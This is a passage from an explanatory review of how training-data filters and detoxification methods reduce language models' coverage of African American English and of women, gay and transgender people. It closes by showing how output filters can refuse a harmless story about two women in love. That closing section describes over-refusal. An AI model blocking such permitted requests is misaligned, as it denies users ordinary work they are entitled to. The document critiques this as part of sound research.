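| URL blocklist | Remove everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose websites or write examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

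Few of the recent reports describe their filtering in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers" but doesn't name them. Stranisci and Hardmeier list no filtering strategy for ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.

That is slightly unfair to OpenAI. As Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma*, the GPT-4 report mentions using word-based rules and classifiers to remove documents that violate OpenAI's usage policies, including erotic ones. But it gives too little detail for an outsider to test how the filters treat any group. The survey also covers models only up to 2024, so it doesn't show what developers disclose now.

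Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxicity of the Commons* that Google and DeepMind did not use Perspective to delete text from the training data of PaLM 2 and Gopher, although the literature often cites both models as examples of filtering with Perspective. Google used Perspective on part of PaLM 2's data to add control tokens, which tell the model how toxic a text is. DeepMind filtered Gopher's data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly removes pornography. Arnett and colleagues also report that the developers of Llama 3 and of FineWeb, a large open web corpus, exclude websites on blocklists. This may work well against pornography, but it does not directly address other kinds of abuse.

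### Removal rates for named people

Because developers publish so little, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters themselves. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. A program found mentions of people by name and looked them up in Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, to find each person's gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

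| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase (a list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
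| Quality filter, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In this test, the word lists and classifiers removed single sentences, but C4's developers deleted the whole page, so the first row understates how much the list removes in practice.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures don't quite support their conclusion that word lists and classifiers always remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The slur list removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men (0.6%) than of Western women (0.5%). Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women at the same rate as mentions of both groups of men. Its higher rate for Western women amounts to four or five extra mentions out of 22,000, too few to support a general claim.

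The other three tools removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same part of the world. The ratio was nearly two for C4's word list and between two and four for the two remaining classifiers. The likely reason is sexual vocabulary. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women before filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would consider many of those removals correct. C4's list may also have removed some mentions of men because of the first name Dick, since "dick" was one of its five most frequent matches.

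C4's list removed mentions of Western people more often than mentions of post-colonial people of the same gender, so mentions of people from outside the West are not generally more likely to be removed.

The text removed also depends on the choice of classifier. In a comparison of three toxicity classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged barely a third of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. Two developers who both report using a toxicity classifier could therefore have deleted largely different text.

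Quality filters removed far more than the other tools, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions. C4's word list would reduce that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give less weight to the loss of mentions of men because quality filters are poor at finding harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other tools had flagged as harmful. This is a good reason not to use a quality filter for safety, but the lost text matters just as much, because a model cannot learn from a deleted page whatever the reason for deleting it.

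Counting named people covers only those famous enough for a Wikidata entry, a group in which men and Westerners are overrepresented. The method misses phrases such as "my deaf brother", cannot detect dialect, and counts a gay Western man only as a Western man. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how these filters treat gay people, Muslims or AAE speakers.

### African American English in twelve corpora

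Deas and colleagues counted AAE documents in 12 open corpora, using the same dialect classifier as the C4 studies.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
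| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear, because Deas and colleagues examined only samples of the four largest corpora, and for two of those the published counts don't match the percentages. Calculated from the counts, the percentages would be 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix.

The table also can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the corpora contain different kinds of text. Dolma was filtered for toxicity but still has a larger share of AAE than C4. This is probably in part because it includes 377 million Reddit documents, and people are more likely to use the dialect in conversation than in articles.

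FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are easier to compare because the second is a filtered version of the first. The developers asked a large language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept the pages that the classifier scored highly. The AAE share of FineWeb-Edu is about one thirtieth of FineWeb's. By comparison, C4's word list lowered the AAE share to about two thirds of its original level.

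Deas and colleagues report 48.6 billion documents in FineWeb and 1.8 billion in FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that the classifier removed roughly 96.3% of all pages and 99.9% of those labelled AAE. These rates look similar because the filter is so strict, but it kept about 3.7% of all pages and only 0.12% of the AAE pages. The AAE retention rate is about 3% of the overall rate, so the filter would fail the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%.

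As in C4, many of the pages labelled AAE are probably lists of rappers' names and search terms, which have no educational value in any dialect. The thirtyfold drop therefore combines a loss of real AAE with a loss of spam, in unknown proportions, and is not proof that the educational classifier penalizes AAE grammar.

### Sixteen filters on the same pages

The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies of quality filters. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) found that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics. Partly because of such work, Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" and call the selection criteria "inherently ideological".

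Deas and colleagues tested dialect more directly by running 16 filters on the same web pages. They took pages from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be WAE. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE pages worse scores on average, making those pages more likely to be removed.

Only one of the 16 filters, the classifier from Dolma, scores toxicity, and it was among the 13. Another identifies English, and the rest measure quality in some way, so the finding is mainly about quality filters. The 16 also seem to include QuRating four times, once for each criterion it scores.

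To put all the filters on a common scale, Deas and colleagues converted each score *x* into

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

and compared the average *z* of the two groups. What a gap in averages does to removal rates again depends on the threshold. Suppose a filter's scores follow a bell curve, with the AAE pages averaging 0.2 standard deviations below the overall mean and the WAE pages 0.2 above it. If the developer discards the lowest-scoring half of all pages, the filter removes about 58% of the AAE pages and 42% of the WAE pages. If the developer discards only the lowest 5%, the rates are about 7% and 3%. The gap in averages is the same both times, but the AAE pages are 1.4 times as likely to disappear in the first case and 2.3 times as likely in the second.

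The sample of AAE pages is a more serious weakness. In C4, AAE speakers recognised their dialect in fewer than a third of the pages that the classifier rated above 80%. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test mostly compared WAE prose with keyword lists and other text that is not AAE. The WAE pages were also about 50% longer on average, and length may affect some of the scores.

Two of the three filters that favoured the AAE pages used Wikipedia as their reference text. We would expect the opposite if the problem were that AAE does not resemble an encyclopedia. These two filters may have favoured the pages because Wikipedia contains many discographies and lists of artists, which look similar to the pages that the dialect classifier mislabels as AAE.

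In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues used AAE from better-documented sources: transcribed interviews with AAE speakers, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the interviews, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. The kind of text clearly affects the scores, but the experiment had no matching WAE texts, so we can't tell how much the dialect contributes. Comparing AAE and WAE interviews on the same subjects would be far more convincing than either experiment.

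Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAE's share more than filtering does. They could categorise the websites of only about 5% of the C4 pages labelled AAE, and most of those pages came from entertainment sites.

### Dolma's audits of its own filters

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and published two audits of its filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma a notable exception in a field that has rarely tried to check or reduce the effects of filtering.

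Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers on comments Jigsaw had released, one to detect hate and the other to detect obscene text, and used them to remove individual sentences from web pages. They compared a threshold of 0.4, which removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, with one of 0.0004, which removed 29.1 to 34.9%. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but Soldaini and colleagues chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach the corpus's target size. They planned stricter thresholds for later versions.

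The researchers tested for dialect bias by scoring comments from Reddit forums about particular countries, including only countries with more than 50,000 comments. At every threshold, the share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than 5% between any two countries, and the researchers concluded that there was "little to no bias".

This conclusion is too strong. If the 5% means percentage points, as seems likely, the differences could still be large relative to the share of comments the filter removes. A filter that flagged 4% of the comments from one country and 8% from another would pass the test while removing twice the share from the second. The test is also valid only if people in a country's forum live there, write in its variety of English and are equally toxic everywhere. Soldaini and colleagues admit that the forums are only "a crude proxy" for dialects.

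A comparison of national varieties would also miss the best-documented bias, which concerns AAE. Soldaini and colleagues could have tested for it by running the toxicity filters on the AAE tweets in Blodgett and colleagues' corpus, which they already used to measure how well their models predict different kinds of text. In the 16-filter test, which did include AAE, Dolma's toxicity classifier scored it less favourably than WAE, though the sample of web pages was doubtful.

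The audit is even less reassuring about stricter filtering. Most comments scored close to 0 or 1, so Soldaini and colleagues argue that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have similar results. But a threshold of 0.0004, far outside that range, would remove comments that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless, and small differences in scores between dialects could then greatly affect which comments are removed.

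The second audit examined the program that removes pages in languages other than English. Dolma keeps a page if its English score is at least 0.5. Soldaini and colleagues ran the program on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine countries, and the program classified every document as English. Most documents would have passed even at a threshold of 0.9.

This is good evidence that a lenient language filter doesn't exclude Indian or Jamaican English wholesale. The result may not hold for C4, whose threshold of 0.99 was much stricter, or for AAE on social media, where Blodgett and colleagues found that language-identification programs make more mistakes.

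### Audits from 2026

In 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended the earlier benchmark from named people to words for gender and origin in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters on sentences from the August 2024 snapshot: C4's word list, the Hatebase slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans.

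Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about group A, nine of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about group B, 50 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 90% of the flagged sentences about A and 50% of those about B, yet it removes only 0.9% of all sentences about A and 5% of those about B. The published figures therefore show that when the filters flag a sentence about transgender people, the list of sexual vocabulary is usually responsible, but they can't show how often the filters flag such sentences.

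The near-total rate for Central Americans looks like an anomaly in the sample, since Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences and HateBERT 0.4%. A few websites that repeat the same sexual terms could produce this pattern. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web pages by language and region to help researchers audit corpora, found that in 34% of the locales it covers, more than half of the pages came from a single website. It also warns that a page's region, inferred from its web address, does not reveal where the author lives.

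Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, automated systems flagged a sentence from what seems to be a review, which described a lesbian character and a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The students saw no reason to remove it. The 88.5% should not be applied to all flagged text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, the result suggests that newer filters also make the kind of mistake Dodge and colleagues found in C4.

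### Which filters now remove more minority text

Quality filters probably account for more of the loss of AAE than toxicity filters do. They usually remove far more text, and many more developers use them, as Longpre and colleagues' list of models showed. The drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu would also still be substantial if most of the lost pages were spam. The size of the effect is uncertain because the dialect labels are unreliable, and not every quality filter disfavors text labelled AAE, as the Wikipedia-based filters show.

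For mentions of gay and transgender people, the evidence against word lists is stronger than the evidence against quality filters, because the lists contain sexual vocabulary. Quality filters could have a larger effect here too, because they remove so much text, but the benchmark measured their effect only on people's names, and the 16-filter test only on dialect.

Most developers run several of these filters in sequence. Soldaini and colleagues found that Dolma's filters overlapped very little in what they removed, so the losses add up. Suppose three unrelated filters each keep AAE pages 80% as often as other pages. Each filter would just pass the four-fifths rule, but AAE pages would survive all three only 51% as often as other pages.

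## What filtering does to a model's coverage of dialects and groups

A filter can delete a large share of a dialect's pages without making the model much worse at the dialect. The remaining pages may be enough to learn from, or the deleted ones may have been lists of rappers' names that contained no dialect. Because the number of deleted pages doesn't measure how much worse the model becomes, a few researchers have trained or modified models and measured the effect directly.

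### Coverage and the loss gap

A model can be good at text about a group (topic coverage) but bad at text in the group's dialect (dialect coverage). Wikipedia has many articles about Black musicians, nearly all of them in standard English, so a model trained only on Wikipedia would learn a lot about the musicians but very little African American English (AAE). Welbl and colleagues consider both kinds of coverage necessary for a fair model, but not sufficient.

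To measure what a filter does to coverage, researchers compare two models on the same text:

loss gap = filtered model's loss − standard model's loss

In the study by Welbl and colleagues, the standard model, trained without the toxicity filter, had a loss of 5.53 per token on AAE tweets and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English (WAE). Its perplexity was therefore about twice as high on AAE (about 252) as on WAE (about 118). Welbl and colleagues think this is probably because C4 contains so little AAE. Anyone who looked only at the filtered model would mistake this existing gap for an effect of the filter.

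The filter has a disparate effect on coverage if the gap is larger for one group's text than for another's.

### Models trained on filtered C4

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on all of C4, and three more on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These filters are very strict. Welbl and colleagues note that comment moderation more often uses thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw aimed its bias corrections at that higher range, so the corrections may not work as well near zero.

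For topic coverage, the researchers used Wikipedia sentences from BOLD, a dataset by Dhamala and colleagues (2021). It has 3,204 sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent. For dialect coverage, they sampled tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE or WAE.

Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but by different amounts:

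- The loss rose more for female actors than for male actors. The unfiltered model had handled the two almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412), so the filter created this difference.
- It rose more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans.
- It rose more for AAE than for WAE, which widened a difference that already existed.

Among the ethnic groups, loss increased most on text about Hispanic Americans. This is surprising because the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on that text, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for text about European Americans. The filter therefore weakened the model even where it had been relatively strong. The paper doesn't explain the result.

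The result for women is also hard to trace to particular deletions. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran Perspective at a threshold of 0.8, it removed mentions of men and women at nearly the same rate. A threshold of 0.05 may remove them at different rates, since it also removes web pages that only slightly resemble toxic comments, and pages about actresses could easily be among them.

### Whether a smaller corpus explains the gaps

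A model trained on 22% of a corpus might do worse simply because it had less text to learn from. The standard control would be a model trained on a random 22% of C4. Welbl and colleagues don't report one, so they have not directly ruled out this explanation.

That explanation is unlikely, though. Each model trained for 300,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or about 77 million sequences in total. The smallest corpus still had 78 million documents, so if a sequence was about as long as a document, the model went through the corpus roughly once. With much longer sequences it would have repeated the text a few times, but Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse on text it hasn't seen. A random cut would also have left AAE's share of the corpus unchanged, so the model would have trained on about as much AAE as before in the same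 number of steps.

The researchers did train a smaller, 417-million-parameter model on unfiltered C4. Its overall loss was about the same as that of the most heavily filtered model, which makes it a useful comparison. The table shows how much each model's loss exceeded that of the unfiltered 1.4-billion-parameter model. The first column covers C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and the second covers those it scored at 0.5 or above.

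| Model | C4, low toxicity score | C4, high toxicity score | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered at 0.2 | +0.03 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | +0.02 | +0.66 | +0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | +0.17 | +0.90 | +0.27 |
| Smaller model, unfiltered | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.32 |

The smaller model was worse by a similar amount on all three kinds of text. The filtered models were worse mainly on text with high toxicity scores, the kind the filter had removed. Even the mildest filter had a large effect there and almost none elsewhere. So the filtered models' weakness depends on which documents were missing from their training data and can't be explained by a general decline in ability. The paper doesn't give the smaller model's results on the actor sentences or the tweets, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for groups.

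A difference in toxicity scores also weakens the comparison between dialects. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. Suppose the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on tweets above 0.5 and by 0.17 on the others, as it did for high- and low-scoring C4 documents. The average loss would then rise by 0.37 for AAE and 0.28 for WAE, even if the model handled equally scored tweets in the two dialects equally well. Some of the larger increase for AAE could therefore reflect reduced coverage of profanity, which a developer may have wanted. But if many of the high scores were false positives, that part of the increase is also harm from the filter.

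Strict filtering also damaged the model in general. In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage using information from much earlier in it. Accuracy fell from 50.1% without filtering to 48.5% at a threshold of 0.2 and 34.9% at 0.05, below the smaller model's 41.9%. People who read the models' output rated it about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, but a loss of coverage can be easy to miss in a few fluent sentences.

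### Detoxifying a model that already exists

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested separately on harmless tweets to avoid the problem of unequally toxic ones. They used pairs of tweets from Groenwold and colleagues (2020), each with an AAE original and a WAE equivalent, and kept those that Perspective scored as nontoxic. They also collected 1,000 nontoxic tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

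They did not train a new model on filtered data. They started with GPT-2 medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model with about 350 million parameters, and detoxified it in four ways:

- **DAPT** continues the model's training on harmless comments, so that it forgets toxic language.
- **PPLM** is the method that shifts the model's internal state towards lower predicted toxicity as it writes.
- **GeDi** uses a second, smaller model to change the probability of each possible next word.
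- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and returns the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

All four relied on labelled comments from Civil Comments. For GeDi, the probability of a word is proportional to

(its probability in the original model) × (the estimated probability that the text is nontoxic if it comes next)^ω

If ω is 0, the second factor is always 1 and nothing changes. As ω grows, any word that the second model associates with toxicity becomes much less likely, however well it fits the sentence.

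Detoxification raised the models' perplexity on all the harmless tweets, but more on AAE tweets and tweets with identity mentions than on WAE tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. This means that loss per token rose by about 0.74 on WAE tweets and by about 1.46, roughly twice as much, on tweets with identity mentions.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between groups with every method that changes perplexity. GeDi is the best-known example. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE before detoxification, and the ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues strengthened detoxification by raising ω. This means that loss rose by about 4.9 nats per token more on AAE than on WAE.

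Xu and colleagues describe the model as performing "almost 400 times worse on AAE", but this figure is a ratio of perplexities, and a single word can change perplexity greatly. If GeDi makes one word in a twenty-token tweet ten billion times less likely, the tweet's loss rises by 23/20, or 1.15 per token, and its perplexity triples even if the other nineteen tokens are as predictable as before. Settings strong enough to produce ratios near 400 also make the model close to useless by this measure. GeDi's default ω of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues lowered it to 0.3 for their main comparison. The figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a sensibly configured system.

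They therefore also had people judge the models' writing. They gave the models the first half of each of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets, and each model wrote 30 more tokens. For each example, three Mechanical Turk workers compared a continuation from a detoxified model with one from the original GPT-2. The workers chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which kept better to the topic and which better matched the style of the prompt.

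All the methods reduced toxicity. But more than 80% of the workers found GeDi less on-topic than the original, and every method except DAPT was rated less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. Given a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the WAE version with an intelligible clause and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

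This test is small. Even if the workers saw all 50 prompts for every method, sampling error on a share near 50% would be about ±14 percentage points for each dialect. Many of the workers also may not have known AAE, which would make them poor judges of fluency in it.

The detoxifying methods were also trained on comments under news articles but tested only on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch accounts for part of the lost quality. It could also account for part of the difference between dialects, because AAE tweets probably resemble news comments less than WAE tweets do. Further training on any standard-English comments, even toxic ones, might make a model worse at AAE. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a random sample of Civil Comments would have tested this for DAPT.

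Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, in which AAE and identity mentions are correlated with toxicity. This is plausible given what Sap, Dixon and their colleagues found about such labels, and it would explain why several quite different methods failed in the same way. But Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with less biased labels, so they go too far when they write in the abstract that they "identify" this as the cause.

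### Why a small loss gap can hide suppression

Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity tests because it doesn't change the underlying model. But the model and filter together still produce some texts more often than others, so the combination has its own loss. Welbl and colleagues calculated how large the loss gap can get, and their result is a reason for caution about the whole method.

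Suppose the model writes a text, and the filter either accepts it or makes the model start again. The filter always accepts text that it considers harmless. It accepts flagged text with a small probability ε, so that the process cannot go on forever. If the model alone would write text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and the filter accepts *x* with probability *c*(*x*), then the two together produce it with probability

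*p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) / *Z*

*Z* is the share of all the model's texts that the filter accepts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least ε, the new probability is at least ε × *p*(*x*). Loss per token is the negative logarithm of a text's probability divided by its number of tokens *n*, so

new loss ≤ old loss + (−ln ε) / *n*

For ε = 0.01 and a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token increases by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. But if the filter flags every text about female actors and little else, the system will produce such texts only about a hundredth as often as before. A researcher who looked only at the loss gap would see almost no change.

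The filter rejects a text once, as a whole, and the calculation spreads the effect of that rejection over all its tokens, so the effect per token is smaller in longer texts. The bound also grows very slowly as the filter gets stricter. Reducing ε from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million only doubles it.

A small increase in average loss can mean that a filter blocks many sentences, as Welbl and colleagues' figures for the BOLD sentences show. With a threshold of 0.01 and ε at one in a hundred million, they calculated that output filtering raised the loss by at most 0.30 for female actors and 0.27 for male actors. For ethnic groups, the increase ranged from 0.21 for European and Asian Americans to 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. Flagging a sentence raises its loss by 18.4 divided by its length in tokens. Assuming an average length of 25 tokens, the filter would have almost completely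 blocked about 41% of the Wikipedia sentences about actresses, and about 28% of the sentences for the groups with an increase of 0.21. At a threshold of 0.05, the increases were between 0.02 and 0.05, which by the same calculation means that the filter flagged about 3 to 7% of the sentences.

If a filter removes half of a dialect's documents at random, a model whose probabilities exactly match the filtered corpus will produce the dialect about half as often. But its loss on a 400-token document in the dialect will rise by no more than ln 2 / 400, or about 0.0017 nats per token. Once the first few words identify the dialect, the model predicts the rest as well as it would have without the filter.

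Real models are far from perfect learners, especially with few examples, which is why Welbl and colleagues found much larger gaps than this. Those gaps measure what the filtered models failed to learn, not how rarely the models would write AAE, or write about women, unprompted. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one is poor evidence that there isn't any, as Welbl and colleagues stress.

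### Recognising toxic language

Filtering also reduces a model's coverage of toxic language itself. Developers may want this when the model is writing, but the model also has to understand a user who describes being called a slur, and moderators increasingly rely on language models to identify abuse.

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 and the Pile with Perspective at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the results. They used a version of C4 made without the blocklist so they could test the blocklist separately. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) to recognise toxic text in three collections: one of posts with offensive implications, one of subtle insults to minorities, and DynaHate, which has hateful and harmless texts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

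The table shows the results for C4. Recognition is the average change in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic text above harmless text. The last column combines several tests of how often the model writes toxic text.

| Filter | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
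| Perspective, 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The models whose output was least toxic were also the worst at recognising toxic text. When the least toxic documents were removed instead, models produced more toxic text and were better at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and the argument for deliberately keeping toxic text in the training data starts from it.

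Several of the differences are too small to rely on, however. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, and the paper gives two scores for the unfiltered C4 model on the posts with offensive implications, 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in another. If the same setup can vary by about two points, a fall of 1 or 2% could be chance, and so could the gain from removing the least toxic documents. The consistent decline as the filter gets stricter is more convincing than any single figure.

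The fall of 5.2% at the strictest threshold is clearly larger than this variation, but it comes almost entirely from DynaHate. In the harder of its two rounds, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. For the subtle insults to minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. After strict filtering, the models could apparently still recognise familiar kinds of abuse but were worse at handling deliberately deceptive examples. On the Pile, a filter that kept about the same share of the data reduced recognition by only 2.7%.

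Again there was no random cut of equal size for comparison, and Longpre and colleagues admit that having less data may explain why their filtered models did worse at answering questions, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. Their quality filters partly settle the question for recognising toxicity. The strictest kept only 45.6% of C4, yet recognition improved by 1.8%, so a smaller corpus evidently does not have to make a model worse at the task. Welbl and colleagues also found a decline in recognition when they trained a simple toxicity classifier on their models' internal states. Its F1 score was 0.73 for the most heavily filtered model, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered one.

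Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on thousands of labelled examples before testing it, and the differences from filtering remained. Later training can therefore fail to make up for what a filter removed, at least in models of this size. The researchers didn't measure coverage of dialects or of groups as topics, but this result is relevant to both.

### Larger and newer models

All of these results come from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, built between 2019 and 2023. No one seems to have published a repeat of the coverage tests in 2025 or 2026 on a much larger model, or on a chatbot after post-training, the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most of the recent work, including studies by Deas et al. and Stranisci et al., measures which texts filters disfavour or remove but does not train models on what is left.

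*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) comes close to the question and includes the control that earlier work lacked, although on a very small scale. BabyLMs are tiny models trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear. The researchers removed every sentence a classifier labeled toxic or hateful, 3.39% of the corpus. General performance fell slightly, while the model's social bias score fell significantly. When they removed the same number of nontoxic sentences instead, performance fell just as much, but bias did not. In this case, having less text caused the small general decline, while losing the toxic sentences caused the change in bias.

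Filtering reduced bias here, and Welbl and colleagues say that it increases bias, but these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of bias. Tests of social bias usually check whether a model favours stereotypes, while Welbl and colleagues were referring to unequal coverage. A filter can reduce stereotyping but make coverage less equal if it removes hostile remarks about a group along with the group's own conversations.

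Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) found in *SLAyiNG* that the training-data mixtures that produced the least stereotyped language models also tended to produce the models that were worst at predicting queer slang. They collected 3,405 harmless sentences from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, covering more than 500 slang terms, and had queer volunteers check a sample. They then tested models with a billion parameters trained on different mixtures, measuring loss in bits per byte so that differences in how text splits into tokens wouldn't skew the comparison. The models did worse on slang from African American and Latino communities than on slang not tied to an ethnic group, and worse on drag and non-binary slang than on that of other queer groups.

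Mixtures containing text from FineWeb generally did worse than those with a Common Crawl mix. This doesn't show that toxicity filtering was responsible, because the mixtures differed in many ways and Veloso and colleagues did not compare the same corpus with and without a filter. The results show that coverage of minority language was still unequal in models from 2025, and that a standard bias test would not have revealed it.

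Studies of newer detoxification methods have tested larger models but report other comparisons. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured perplexity on neutral text in several languages. It found that detoxification harmed the models' general knowledge. *UniDetox* (2025) detoxified models with about 7 billion parameters and reports perplexity close to that of the originals. Such an average can change little even when perplexity on AAE rises sharply, if AAE makes up a tiny part of the test text. *UniDetox* also found that one steering method, at the same setting, raised perplexity to 52 in one of these models but had only a mild effect in another of similar size. If the effect varies that much between similar models, results from GPT-2 medium are a poor guide to current ones.

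Larger models may well do better, because what a model learns about a dialect probably depends more on the number of training examples than on the dialect's share of the corpus, and corpora have grown enormously. By Deas and colleagues' counts, AAE's share of FineWeb is less than half its share of C4, but FineWeb still has about 15 million documents labelled AAE, about fifty times as many as C4. Many of the labels in both corpora are wrong, but a model trained on FineWeb could still easily have better dialect coverage than the models Welbl and colleagues tested, despite heavier filtering.

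That would not make the loss gap zero, since the same model might have done better still with the missing text. Increasing model size has not removed the difference between dialects either. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models with up to 70 billion parameters still tended to prefer standard English after a passage in AAE. Whether filtering contributes to that preference is unknown. Finding out would require training two large models that differ only in the filter, which few organisations outside the major developers could afford.

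## How output filters treat dialect and identity

Many services check text before showing it to the user, so a chatbot can fail to write about gay couples even if its training data covered them well. These output filters are applied after the model has been trained. A filter may be a toxicity classifier or a guard model, which is a language model trained to detect violations of a written safety policy. Some services check the user's prompt, some check the model's draft, and some check both.

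### One love story, several ways to block it

Suppose a user types "Write a short story about two women who fall in love", and the filter overestimates the sexual content of any text about lesbians.

A service that checks prompts scores the request first. If the score is over the threshold, the service sends the user a stock refusal instead of passing the request to the model. Otherwise the model writes a draft, and the filter scores that. A draft contains far more that could raise the score, such as a kiss or the word "lesbian", than a one-line request does. If the draft scores too high, the service can block it, replace it with a refusal, or have the model write another.

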